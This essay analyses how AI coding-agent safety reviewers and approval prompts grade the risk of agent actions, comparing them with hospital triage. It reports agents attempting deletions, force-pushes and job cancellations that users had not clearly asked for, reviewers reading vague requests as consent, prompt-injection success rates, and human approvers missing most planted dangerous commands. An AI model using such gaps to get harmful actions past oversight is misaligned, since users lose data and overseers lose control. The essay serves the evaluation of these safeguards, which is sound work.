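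The 17% is nine misses in 52 cases, so it is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

The measured miss rate is probably lower than the true one because of how Anthropic collected the 52 cases. Each came from a session in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the filter and compared reviewer designs on these cases, and a reviewer usually does somewhat worse on cases its developers haven't used this way.

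The two results don't show whether the Codex or the Claude Code reviewer is more accurate. The Codex reviewer's miss rate for overreach is lower, at 9.7%, but that rate falls inside the interval for Claude Code and comes from invented cases.

Even a low rate of wrong blocks can affect many sessions. If a reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. Wrong blocks alone could produce that figure, even if none of Gusto's sessions had contained a dangerous action.

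### Confusing severity with consent

A reviewer has to judge how much harm an action could do and whether the user agreed to it. The user's consent affects whether the action should run, but not how severe it is. For example, deleting a production database does the same damage whether or not the user asked for it.

Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer correctly detected that the agent was about to delete something, change shared infrastructure or force-push (overwrite a project's saved history). But it then treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), which doesn't mention overwriting history. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the new one.

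If Anthropic is describing the nine misses among its real cases, "most" could mean as few as five. The explanation is still plausible, because requests to agents are often vague about methods and targets. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The user had clearly agreed to the goal, but not to that target. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

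A reviewer also makes mistakes when it can't see evidence of the user's consent. When Anthropic gave the reviewer only the agent's tool calls, the reviewer had the lowest miss rate of any version tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A reviewer that knows only how dangerous an action is can't tell whether the user asked for it.

Consent is even harder to judge when an agent delegates work to a second agent. The first agent's instructions appear where the user's messages normally would, so the reviewer may treat them as the user's wishes. Auto mode therefore also reviews the task before the first agent hands it over, while the user's own messages are still available.

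When auto mode allows a dangerous action, the decision alone doesn't show whether the reviewer misjudged the harm or what the user wanted. A severity level is ambiguous in the same way if graders lower it for requested actions, because LOW could mean that an action is harmless or that it is harmful but authorised. Someone searching the logs for dangerous actions would then miss the authorised ones.

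Codex used to have this problem. Its first reviewer approved an action only if its risk score was below 80, according to Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, a profile of a developer who worked on it. An early version of the instructions also had the reviewer mark an action as low or medium risk if the user had explicitly requested it, so the same deletion could receive different risk levels depending on what the user had typed.

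Codex now records authorisation separately from risk, and OpenAI (2026) says that its reviewer can approve high-risk actions when the user has sufficiently authorised them. Separate ratings make decisions easier to check, but one model makes both judgements and may still rate an action as less risky because the user requested it. A simple test would be to present the same action with and without an explicit request, which should change only the authorisation rating. OpenAI's published results cover only approvals and denials, so they don't show how accurate either rating is.

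Explicit instructions also seem to strongly influence auto mode's decisions. In *Ajar* (2026), an outside test of agent defences, auto mode allowed every action tested when the instruction was in the user's message.

Some harms may be serious enough that a reviewer shouldn't accept consent at all. Anthropic has added a category of actions, covering sending code or secrets to an outside destination, that auto mode is designed never to approve. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Codex treats actions it rates as critical risk in a similar way. These limits protect against misreading consent, but only if the reviewer recognises that an action belongs in the category.

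### Did auto mode reduce harm in real sessions?

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of harm, with 0 for something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

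At level 7 or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The difference may come partly from how users chose between the modes. Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who followed that advice would have put more of the most dangerous work in the manual group, so that group would have more serious accidents even if both methods prevented them equally well.

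These rates also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode's rate could be lower just because monitoring flagged more sessions without serious harm. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. Serious unintended harm would then have occurred in 63 flagged sessions in each mode (6.3% of 1,000 and 2.4% of 2,625), so the two modes would have been equally safe by this measure. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its monitoring flagged in each mode, or what share of all sessions they were.

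The model's ratings could also favour auto mode, especially through the consent scale. A session counted only if the grader decided that the user hadn't explicitly asked for the harmful action, and this is the judgement that auto mode's reviewer most often gets wrong. If the grader also reads vague requests as consent, it will excuse many of the actions that the reviewer wrongly allowed. Ratings by people who didn't know which mode each session had used would help to rule this out. Errors in rating severity are less of a concern because they would probably affect both groups, and the consistent gap across levels suggests that the choice of level 7 isn't responsible.

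At least one bias may instead make auto mode look worse than it is. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, so each session may contain more actions and more chances for something to go wrong. Comparing harm per action rather than per session might make auto mode look better.

Auto mode plausibly prevents some harm that manual approval would allow. In a separate Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. But the flagged sessions don't provide a good estimate of how much harm it prevents.

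### Adversarial and outside tests

Anthropic now also tells the reviewer whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination, and whether a command could discard unsaved changes. It made some of these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That figure combines attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic with others that it had withheld. On the withheld attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the original reviewer also missed 12% of the withheld attacks, the improved one would miss about 7.8%, so most of the improvement seems to extend to new attacks. Anthropic warns that the rates don't apply to ordinary use, where the agent isn't under attack. It doesn't report whether the changes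 led to more false blocks, and its August announcement gives no new rates for the two stages.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using the versions available on 17 July:

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, three models, with auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, recent models, with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
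| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and full access | 19.03% |

This is weak evidence about auto mode's reviewer, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The Codex reviewer could have made more of a difference, but full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the drop from 19.03% to 5.83% shows their combined effect. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. The test also didn't include the safeguards in either company's own browser tools.

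In a test that neither company commissioned, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Shall We Approve?*) compared their own approval system with six existing ones, including auto mode. In 682 tasks where carrying out a reasonable-looking request carelessly would cause harm, between 14.8% and 21.2% of runs with the existing systems ended in harm. In another 102 tasks, where the command looked ordinary but a program it started did the damage, the range was 35.3% to 94.1%. Their own system, which tries each command in a sandbox and judges its effects before keeping them, had harm rates of 6.7% and 7.8% on the two sets of tasks.

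The researchers measured these miss rates using Claude Code's own rules and review process, but with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so they aren't the miss rates of auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The results also depend on how often the agent proposed something harmful. The researchers built the second set of tasks themselves, to test the kind of hidden harm their system is designed to find.

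The weakness they identify doesn't depend on the exact rates, though. A standard command for clearing out old build files may delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a file in each project defines what the command does. A reviewer that reads only the conversation and the command can't tell the two cases apart, however carefully it reasons. The Codex reviewer can run read-only checks, so it could open that file first, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

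## What does a wrong grade cost when each level triggers a fixed response?

A wrong grade matters only if it changes what the system does. Under-grading allows harm, although in medicine the damage to patients is harder to measure than their death rates suggest. Over-grading is also risky, because it uses up the attention of the people who are supposed to catch dangerous cases. In one Anthropic study, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted among the approval prompts.

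### The expected cost of a grade

The average cost per action depends on three things for each combination of true level i and assigned level j. Let π_i be the share of actions whose true level is i, and let q_ij be the chance that the grader gives such an action level j. Let C_ij be the cost of giving it the response for level j. Then:

Expected cost per action = Σ_i Σ_j π_i × q_ij × C_ij

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are truly low severity, 90 medium and 10 high. The system asks a person about actions the agent grades HIGH and runs the rest, as OpenHands does by default. Each question counts as a loss of 1 unit, and running a high-severity action without asking counts as a loss of 200. Assume for now that the person always answers correctly.

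| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 50 low actions graded medium | 5 high actions graded medium |
| Accuracy | 95% | 99.5% |
| Questions asked | 10 | 5 |
| High-severity actions run without asking | 0 | 5 |
| Total cost | 10 | 1,005 |

Grader B makes a tenth as many mistakes as grader A but costs about 100 times as much. All of A's mistakes confuse two levels that trigger the same response, so they never change the response.

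### When to stop an action

For a system that can only run or stop an action, the formula leads to a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the action would do harm, c the cost of a needless stop, and m the cost of a missed harm. Running the action costs p × m on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × c. Stopping is cheaper when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

p > c / (c + m)

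If a missed harm is 9 times as bad as a needless stop, the system should stop actions with more than a 10% chance of harm. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Applying this rule requires both the severity of the harm and its likelihood, and a single label such as HIGH doesn't give both.

The rule assigns no penalty to correct decisions. That is roughly right for an agent that can find a safer method after a refusal, but stopping a dangerous action may still delay a task the user needs done.

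### Applying the rule to auto mode

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's fast filter alone and for both stages together, but not how common dangerous actions are. The table below uses an assumed rate of 10 dangerous actions per 10,000 reviewed, and adds two extreme policies for comparison. The last column gives the range in which each policy has the lowest loss of the four.

| Policy | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Cheapest if one miss costs as much as |
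|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 10 | 0 | fewer than 5 needless blocks |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 | 5 to 780 needless blocks |
| Fast filter alone | 0.66 | 849 | 780 to 14,000 needless blocks |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,990 | more than 14,000 needless blocks |

The second stage avoids about 809 needless blocks but lets through 1.04 additional dangerous actions, or about 780 avoided blocks per additional miss. It is therefore worthwhile only if an average miss does less harm than 780 needless blocks.

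Anthropic says a needless block usually leads to one retry. If each retry takes a minute, 780 retries take 13 hours. The second stage would then be worth having for an agent whose mistakes typically lose an afternoon's work, but not for one whose mistakes typically destroy a production database. Blocks also become more disruptive as they accumulate, because auto mode hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session. The filter alone would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions.

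The break-even figure depends heavily on the assumed danger rate. It equals the number of harmless actions per dangerous one multiplied by 0.78, which is the 8.1-point fall in the false-block rate divided by the 10.4-point rise in the miss rate. The figure would be about 7,800 if 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, and about 77 if 100 in 10,000 were.

The break-even figure is also uncertain because Anthropic measured both miss rates on the same 52 real cases. The second stage adds about five misses among those cases, a share with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 21%. The break-even figure could therefore be anywhere from about 400 to 2,500 at the assumed danger rate.

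If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the ten is about 84% (1 − 0.83^10). With the fast filter alone, the chance would be about half.

The errors probably aren't independent, since a reviewer that reads one vague request as consent may do the same with the next. In the extreme case, the ten actions are so alike that the reviewer either catches them all or misses them all. The chance of any miss is then only 17%, but the average number of misses is still 1.7, the same as if the errors were independent.

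### What a fixed response loses

A level contains less information than the grader had. Suppose that 100 actions share a level, 99 of them with a 0.01% chance of harm and one with a 50% chance. Count each needless stop as one unit of loss and each missed harm as 100. Running all 100 actions would lose about 51 units on average, and stopping them all would lose about 99. Running the 99 and stopping the other one would lose only about 1.5, but a system can't do that if it gives every action in a level the same response.

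Hospitals have a similar problem with the fast track, a separate area where doctors treat less urgent patients quickly. Some emergency departments send every patient at level 4 or 5 there, and nobody else. In *Emergency Care Efficiency vs. Quality*, Hao, Sun and Xu studied two Canadian hospitals where nurses could choose more freely. Their method was designed to separate the effect of the fast track from differences between patients. The fast track shortened the average visit by 0.89 hours, but it raised the rate of return visits within 48 hours by 8.2% for patients with complex problems and 2.3% for those with problems of medium complexity. Fast-track doctors ordered fewer tests and spent less time with both groups, which suits simple cases better than complicated ones.

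Fixed responses also make small differences in judgement matter. If a system blocks actions that score 0.60 or more for risk, it runs one that scores 0.59 and blocks one that scores 0.61. The loss from such an error depends on where the boundary is. If p is the chance of harm, c the loss from stopping a harmless action and m the loss from running a harmful one, the expected loss from running an action is p(c + m) − c higher than from stopping it. With c at 1 and m at 999, the difference is zero for an action with a 0.1% chance of harm, 1 unit at 0.2%, and 99 units at 10%.

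Mistakes near the boundary therefore do little harm if the boundary is at the break-even probability, even though they completely change the response, but they can do a lot of harm if it is somewhere else. OpenHands, for example, asks the user to confirm deletions by default but not file edits, even though an edit that overwrites the only copy of a file does as much damage as deleting it.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

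Engineers and managers often combine levels of frequency and severity in a risk matrix, a table that gives each pair a risk level such as low, medium or high. Codex's rules combine risk with the user's authorisation in a similar way.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyses these tables mathematically and finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. A matrix can also give very different risks the same level, or give the smaller of two risks the higher level.

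Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's simplest example of the last problem. Frequency and severity can each be low or high. A hazard is high risk if both are high, medium if one is, and low if neither is. More severe hazards are rarer, so that frequency = z − severity. The hazards below use scales from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 0.5 and z at 0.75:

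| Severity | Frequency | Risk (severity × frequency) | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

With these numbers, every hazard rated medium carries less risk than every hazard rated low. Anyone who used the matrix to decide which hazards to deal with first would do worse than by choosing at random.

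An agent's actions may follow the same pattern, since the commands it runs often are mostly harmless and the most destructive ones are rare. The stopping rule avoids the reversal because it uses the probability and cost directly instead of sorting each into levels first.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's example requires, and the low-risk level covered a thousandfold range of risk. But the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher level, and they found a reversal only after adding invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem is real but limited in this case. The test was fairly easy because none of the 12 infections fell in the top two risk levels.

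In response to Cox, Levine proposed logarithmic scales, on which each level covers a tenfold range, to reduce how often very different risks are grouped together. *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013) accepts that matrices can misrank hazards and emphasises Cox's objection to treating a cell's colour as a decision. The best use of resources depends on more than likelihood and severity.

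Practitioners defend matrices mainly as an aid to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018) says that they keep workshops on track and that the discussion can be more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. But in two online experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues found that matrices did not always inform people better than plain text.

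These defences depend on someone thinking about the rating before acting on it. An agent system with fixed responses skips that step, so Cox's criticism applies to it more strongly than to a workshop.

### Does under-triage harm patients?

Triage mistakes often leave sicker patients waiting longer than healthier ones, according to *Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation*, which covers 108 emergency departments. The resulting harm is hard to measure because under-triaged patients differ from others in ways that also affect their outcomes.

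In some studies, the way the reference grade is set creates part of the association between wrong grades and bad outcomes. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) examined 96,071 visits to a Brazilian hospital. The treating doctor graded each patient again at the end of the visit, and the nurse's original grade was in a different urgency group for 17% of visits. Under-triaged patients were more likely to be admitted to hospital or need critical care than patients whom nurses had correctly placed in the same group. But the doctors already knew what had happened when they chose their grades, so they would probably give an urgent grade to a patient who went to intensive care, whether or not the wait had done any harm.

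Rehn, Eken and colleagues (2009), in *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, studied 2,221 severely injured patients at a hospital in Oslo. For 219 of them (10%), the hospital had not called its trauma team, the specialists who meet seriously injured patients on arrival. Of these patients, 19% died within 30 days, compared with 16% of those the team met. That difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 1.27, 95% interval 0.89 to 1.81). After adjustment for injury severity, the odds of death were 2.34 times as high for patients whose arrival had not prompted a call to the team (1.59 to 3.43).

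Rehn and colleagues emphasise the adjusted figure, but it doesn't account for age. About 34% of the under-triaged patients were over 70, compared with 7% of the others, and older people are more likely to die of the same injury. In the national figures for 2023 in *The Norwegian national trauma registry*, 36 of the 38 under-triaged patients who died were over 64, and 37 had been hurt in low-energy falls. Some of them might have died even with a trauma team waiting.

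Unmeasured differences between patients can make good care look dangerous. In *Association of In-Hospital Mortality and Trauma Team Activation*, severely injured patients had 1.8 times the odds of dying if a trauma team met them, even after adjustment for other factors. This is probably because hospitals call the team for patients who look closest to death. Among patients whose only injury was to the brain, the study found no association between under-triage and hospital deaths after adjustment.

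Delays in treatment measure the effect of under-triage more directly than deaths do. Sax and colleagues found that, among patients with bleeding around the brain who received blood pressure medicine, the order for it came 33 minutes later if they had been under-triaged. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta waited 9 minutes longer for a chest scan to be ordered and 18 minutes longer for a heart-rate drug to be ordered. Subtle symptoms may again explain part of these delays.

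Two studies come closer to showing cause because they compare patients who happened to get different nurses. In *Just a Minute*, Woodworth and Holmes used 187,149 visits to a large US emergency department, where some triage nurses were stricter than others about what counted as urgent. The researchers identified the strict nurses by their grades for sprained ankles, which vary little in severity. Getting a strict nurse meant waiting about 4 minutes longer for patients at level 1 or 2, and about 9 minutes longer for patients at level 2 or 3.

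Woodworth and Holmes use these differences to estimate that an extra hour of waiting raises the cost of a patient's care by 30% around the boundary between levels 1 and 2, and by 21% between levels 2 and 3. They detected no effect between levels 3 and 4. They interpret the higher costs as a sign that patients got worse while they waited. In a simple comparison, each extra hour is instead associated with 8% lower costs, because the sickest patients cost the most to treat and are seen first.

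The 30% estimate is based on a small difference. At that rate, four minutes raises costs by only about 2%, and something other than waiting could also produce a gap of that size. For example, lenient nurses put more mildly ill patients into levels 1 and 2, so their patients at those levels would cost less on average even if waiting did no harm. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and diagnosis, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

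Suzuki (2024), in *Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, used a similar method for people who phoned a nurse advice line. Borderline callers who went to an emergency department because of which nurse took their call were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be admitted to hospital within three days. The study found no difference in short-term deaths, although deaths are rare enough that it could have missed a small effect. Suzuki concludes that efforts to direct such patients to less urgent care are probably justified.

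Both methods measure only patients whom one nurse would grade higher than another nurse would. If the boundary is in a sensible place, a wrong grade should do the least harm in these cases. Neither study can show what happens when a nurse places a clearly critical patient at level 3, so their results give no reassurance about that kind of error.

### When over-triage costs lives

Trauma systems accept over-triage to avoid missing serious injuries. According to Rehn and colleagues, the American College of Surgeons considers 5% under-triage acceptable and expects it to come with 25% to 50% over-triage. Under-triage is the share of severely injured patients who don't get a trauma team, and over-triage is the share of team calls that are for patients without severe injuries. At these rates, for every 100 severely injured patients, a hospital would call the team for 95 of them and make between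 32 and 95 needless calls for other patients.

Many systems miss the targets:

| Setting | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo, patients brought by paramedics | 17% | 66% |
| Oslo, patients brought by anaesthetists | 2% | 35% |
| French Alps, patients without a severity grade | 37.2% | 57.3% |
| French Alps, patients with a severity grade | 17.6% | 76.6% |
| Children at four Danish trauma centres | – | 81% to 95% |

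The French figures come from *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients* and count admissions to the wrong kind of trauma centre, not calls for a team. The Danish figures come from *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark*. In France, grading patients before they reached hospital was associated with fewer misses and more needless admissions to major centres. In Oslo, the anaesthetists made fewer errors of both kinds, so better judgement may reduce one error without increasing the other. But they also saw more seriously injured patients, which by itself lowers over-triage.

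By these definitions, auto mode in the worked example has 17% under-triage and 83% over-triage, because 40 of its 48 blocks are needless. That isn't necessarily bad, since a retry takes far fewer resources than a trauma team.

On an ordinary day, a needless trauma call mostly wastes staff time. After a bombing, many casualties reach the hospital at once, and treating a patient with minor injuries as urgent may delay care for someone who is bleeding to death. In an address to trauma surgeons, Frykberg (2002) compared terrorist bombings and linked higher rates of such over-triage to higher death rates among critically injured survivors.

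This comparison can't establish that over-triage caused the deaths. A larger or more chaotic attack could increase both. Researchers also use the number of critically injured patients to calculate both measures, so changing that count changes both. Suppose a hospital admits 100 casualties and 5 die. If researchers count 50 of them as critically injured, over-triage is 50% and the death rate is 10%. If they count only 25, over-triage is 75% and the death rate is 20%, even though the patients and their care are the same.

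Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, used a computer simulation to vary triage accuracy, hospitals' treatment capacity, and how quickly critically injured patients die without treatment. In most of the simulated disasters, triage accuracy mattered less than the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Triage Study Challenges Notions of Emergency Medical Response to Disaster* adds that some over-triage is useful because it helps staff avoid missing people who need urgent care.

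Armstrong, Frykberg and colleagues (2008) replied that the evidence does support a link between over-triage and deaths. The two positions are partly compatible, because over-triage can do serious harm when it fills capacity that critical patients need, but much less harm when there is capacity to spare.

### Approval prompts and the people who answer them

An agent that asks permission uses some of the user's limited attention. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%.

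People who read every request carefully could still have a high approval rate. If only 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Other behaviour is more concerning. Users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they are more careful when a question seems worth their time. About 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

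Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect, because only the text was different. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands:

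| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

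Adding these testers to auto mode would have helped very little. They caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, well below their overall rate. Commands that were hard for auto mode seem to have been hard for people too, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the protection from using both.

The study's testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a production database. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default.

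The study doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, so it can't show the consequences of both kinds of error. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. The actions auto mode missed in real use were mostly ones the user seemed to have requested, and the study may have included few of those.

Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. People who click quickly would see more prompts, so they could make up more of the group that reached 50. Randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

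Even with these limits, a gap this large is hard to explain away, and it changes when asking is worthwhile. Let k be the cost of a question and d the share of dangerous actions that the person stops. Ignoring the cost of needless refusals, asking is better than simply running the action when:

p > k / (d × m)

If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a question, asking a person who catches every harm is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.1%. The threshold rises to about 0.7% for someone who catches 13.6% of harms, and to 2% for someone who catches 5%. If the questions themselves cause people to catch fewer harms, each needless question also makes later answers less reliable.

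The response that a grade triggers can matter more than the grader's accuracy. Suppose that auto mode's fast filter asked a person about each action it flagged, instead of blocking the action or passing it to the second stage. In the worked example, the filter would flag about 9.3 of the 10 dangerous actions and 849 harmless ones. A person as inattentive as the average tester would stop only 1.3 of the dangerous actions, so 8.7 of the 10 would run, compared with 1.7 under the two-stage reviewer. People might pay more attention if they knew that a filter had flagged each action, but only about one question in 92 would concern a dangerous one.

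## What makes severity grades more reliable?

In one Canadian study, nurses made about 70% fewer triage errors when software guided them through the written scale. A language model also became more accurate and consistent when it had to follow a written guideline. Language models tend to miss the same cases, which limits the benefit of adding graders. Each method also has a drawback, such as extra time, more actions wrongly blocked or grades that ignore context.

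### Written criteria and training for people

*Interrater agreement and time it takes to assign* (2019) tested eCTAS, software that helps nurses apply the Canadian triage scale. In seven Ontario emergency departments, an expert watched nurses triage 752 patients before the departments began using the software and 739 afterwards, and independently assigned each patient a triage level.

| | Before | With eCTAS |
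|---|---|---|
| Nurse chose the expert's level | 75.4% | 92.7% |
| Nurse graded too low | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Nurse graded too high | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Median triage time | 312 seconds | 347 seconds |

The extra 35 seconds per patient would take nearly 1,000 hours of nurses' time a year in a department with 100,000 visits. The improvement may also have been smaller than it looked, because the expert was in the department and could probably tell which nurses had the software, and because both graders saw the same interview.

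Agreement was much lower when two nurses questioned each patient separately. Dong, Bullard and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system*, studied an earlier Canadian tool that both nurses used. Unweighted kappa was only 0.30 for the 513 patients with complete records. (The 0.40 given earlier for what seem to be the same patients matches the linearly weighted kappa in this study.)

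The two nurses must have agreed on about 53% of patients, given the kappa and the number of patients each nurse placed at each level. They disagreed on about 240 patients but overrode the software's level only 63 times, so most of the disagreement must have come from what they measured, heard or entered. Software can standardize how facts are turned into a level, but two nurses may still collect different facts.

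In a second phase, eight experienced volunteers reached a kappa of 0.40 after three more hours of training. The confidence intervals for the two phases overlap, and the volunteers may have been better at triage to begin with. A Korean study, *Effect of problem-based learning on severity classification agreement by triage nurses*, found a larger change. Weighted kappa between the triage nurses and expert nurses rose from 0.69 and 0.67 in two months of 2018 to 0.82 and 0.83 in the same months of 2019, after problem-based training. Other changes during that year could have contributed.

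Closer agreement with a triage scale doesn't guarantee safer care. McLeod, in *Influence of electronic triage decision-support on hospital admission*, found that eCTAS seemed to move patients to less urgent levels. Hospital admission rates then rose among patients at levels 3 and 4, as one would expect if those levels now included sicker patients. McLeod says it is unknown whether the change was appropriate.

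### Written criteria for models

In October 2026, *ALLMTS* described a telephone triage system that limits what the model decides. GPT-5.2 reads a nurse's note, chooses one of 314 published guidelines and answers its yes-or-no questions. Software then recommends the most urgent kind of care for which any answer is yes. The developers compared this with three simpler uses of the same model:

| Method | Correct on 566 cases | Of 50 cases run ten times: always right | Always wrong | Answer changed |
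|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers the guideline's questions | 95% | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| Model reads the guideline, then chooses | 90% | 43 | 1 | 6 |
| Model alone | 47% | 28 | 12 | 10 |
| Model with web search | 50% | 28 | 9 | 13 |

The first column covers 14 detailed recommendations, while the repeated runs used five levels of urgency. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline. Making it answer every question added another five percentage points.

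The test favoured the system because the guidelines' publisher wrote each case to match a particular question. On two sets of cases from other sources, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that many of those cases gave too little information to decide without asking the caller something else.

A fixed set of questions can also leave out what matters. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote et al., 2026) compared a prompted GPT-5.2 with a rule-based tool that calculated a patient's acuity level from a few patient details and yes-or-no symptoms. Across 20 runs of each of 40 cases, the rule-based tool always gave the same level for a given case, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common level 85% of the time. But on 10,030 hospital records, the rule-based tool graded 29.8% of patients too low, compared with 13.1% for GPT-5.2.

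The two tools differed in several ways, so this result doesn't show that the fixed questions caused the extra errors. The rule-based tool had one advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to the same records. The nurses who set the reference levels could see the patients and their vital signs, which neither tool received.

For an agent, the written questions could cover facts that software can check, such as whether a command deletes anything, whether a backup exists, and who can read data at its destination. The severity level would then depend less on how the model interprets a word like "dangerous".

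### Comparing cases in pairs

Another approach is to ask the grader which of two cases is more serious. This may be easier than assigning a severity level, because the grader doesn't have to decide where one level ends and the next begins.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) tested three small open models on deciding which of two emergency patients doctors should see first. The 500 patients came from a Boston hospital's records. Each run compared a random 40% of the 124,750 possible pairs, and software combined the answers into a ranking.

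The researchers looked for circular preferences, such as placing patient A before B, B before C, and C before A. Their published figures imply that between 2.5% and 4.5% of groups of three were circular, compared with 25% if the models had chosen at random. Each model's rankings were also similar across two runs, with about 5% of pairs in opposite orders (a Kendall's tau of about 0.90).

Pokharel and colleagues found that the model with the fewest circular preferences didn't produce the most stable rankings. But the three models' rankings of emergency patients were almost equally stable (0.895 to 0.897), so the number of circular preferences is more useful for comparing them.

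The study didn't compare pairwise comparison with assigning levels directly, so it doesn't show that pairwise comparison is more reliable. The prompt also asked for each patient's ESI level, so the models may have compared the levels instead of the patients. Each run took about 100 comparisons per patient, whereas assigning a level directly takes one judgement.

Ranking actions by severity isn't enough to decide which ones an agent system should run, because the highest-ranked command in a list of 200 may still be harmless. Someone must also choose the point in the ranking above which the system asks a person or blocks the action. Staff in a waiting room can use a ranking without a cutoff because they only need to know whom to see next.

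A developer could have the model compare each new action with a set of reference actions. Suppose people rank 15 examples from harmless to ruinous and mark the point where the model should start asking questions. The model could place a new action in the ranking with four comparisons, starting at the middle example and halving the remaining list each time. This would make the boundary visible, but the developer would still have to choose it well. The model's comparisons could also be circular, with A judged worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Near the boundary, that could change whether the model asks.

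### Fixing the level by type of action

Fixed rules always give the same action the same grade, but they ignore context, so a trivial deletion gets the same grade as a ruinous one. They also work much better on harms their developers expected. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 text-matching rules on 560 written examples of actions that a system should block. The rules missed about 6% of the examples in two collections that their developers had used to tune or repair them. They missed 53% in a third collection, which covered areas the rules weren't designed for, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains.

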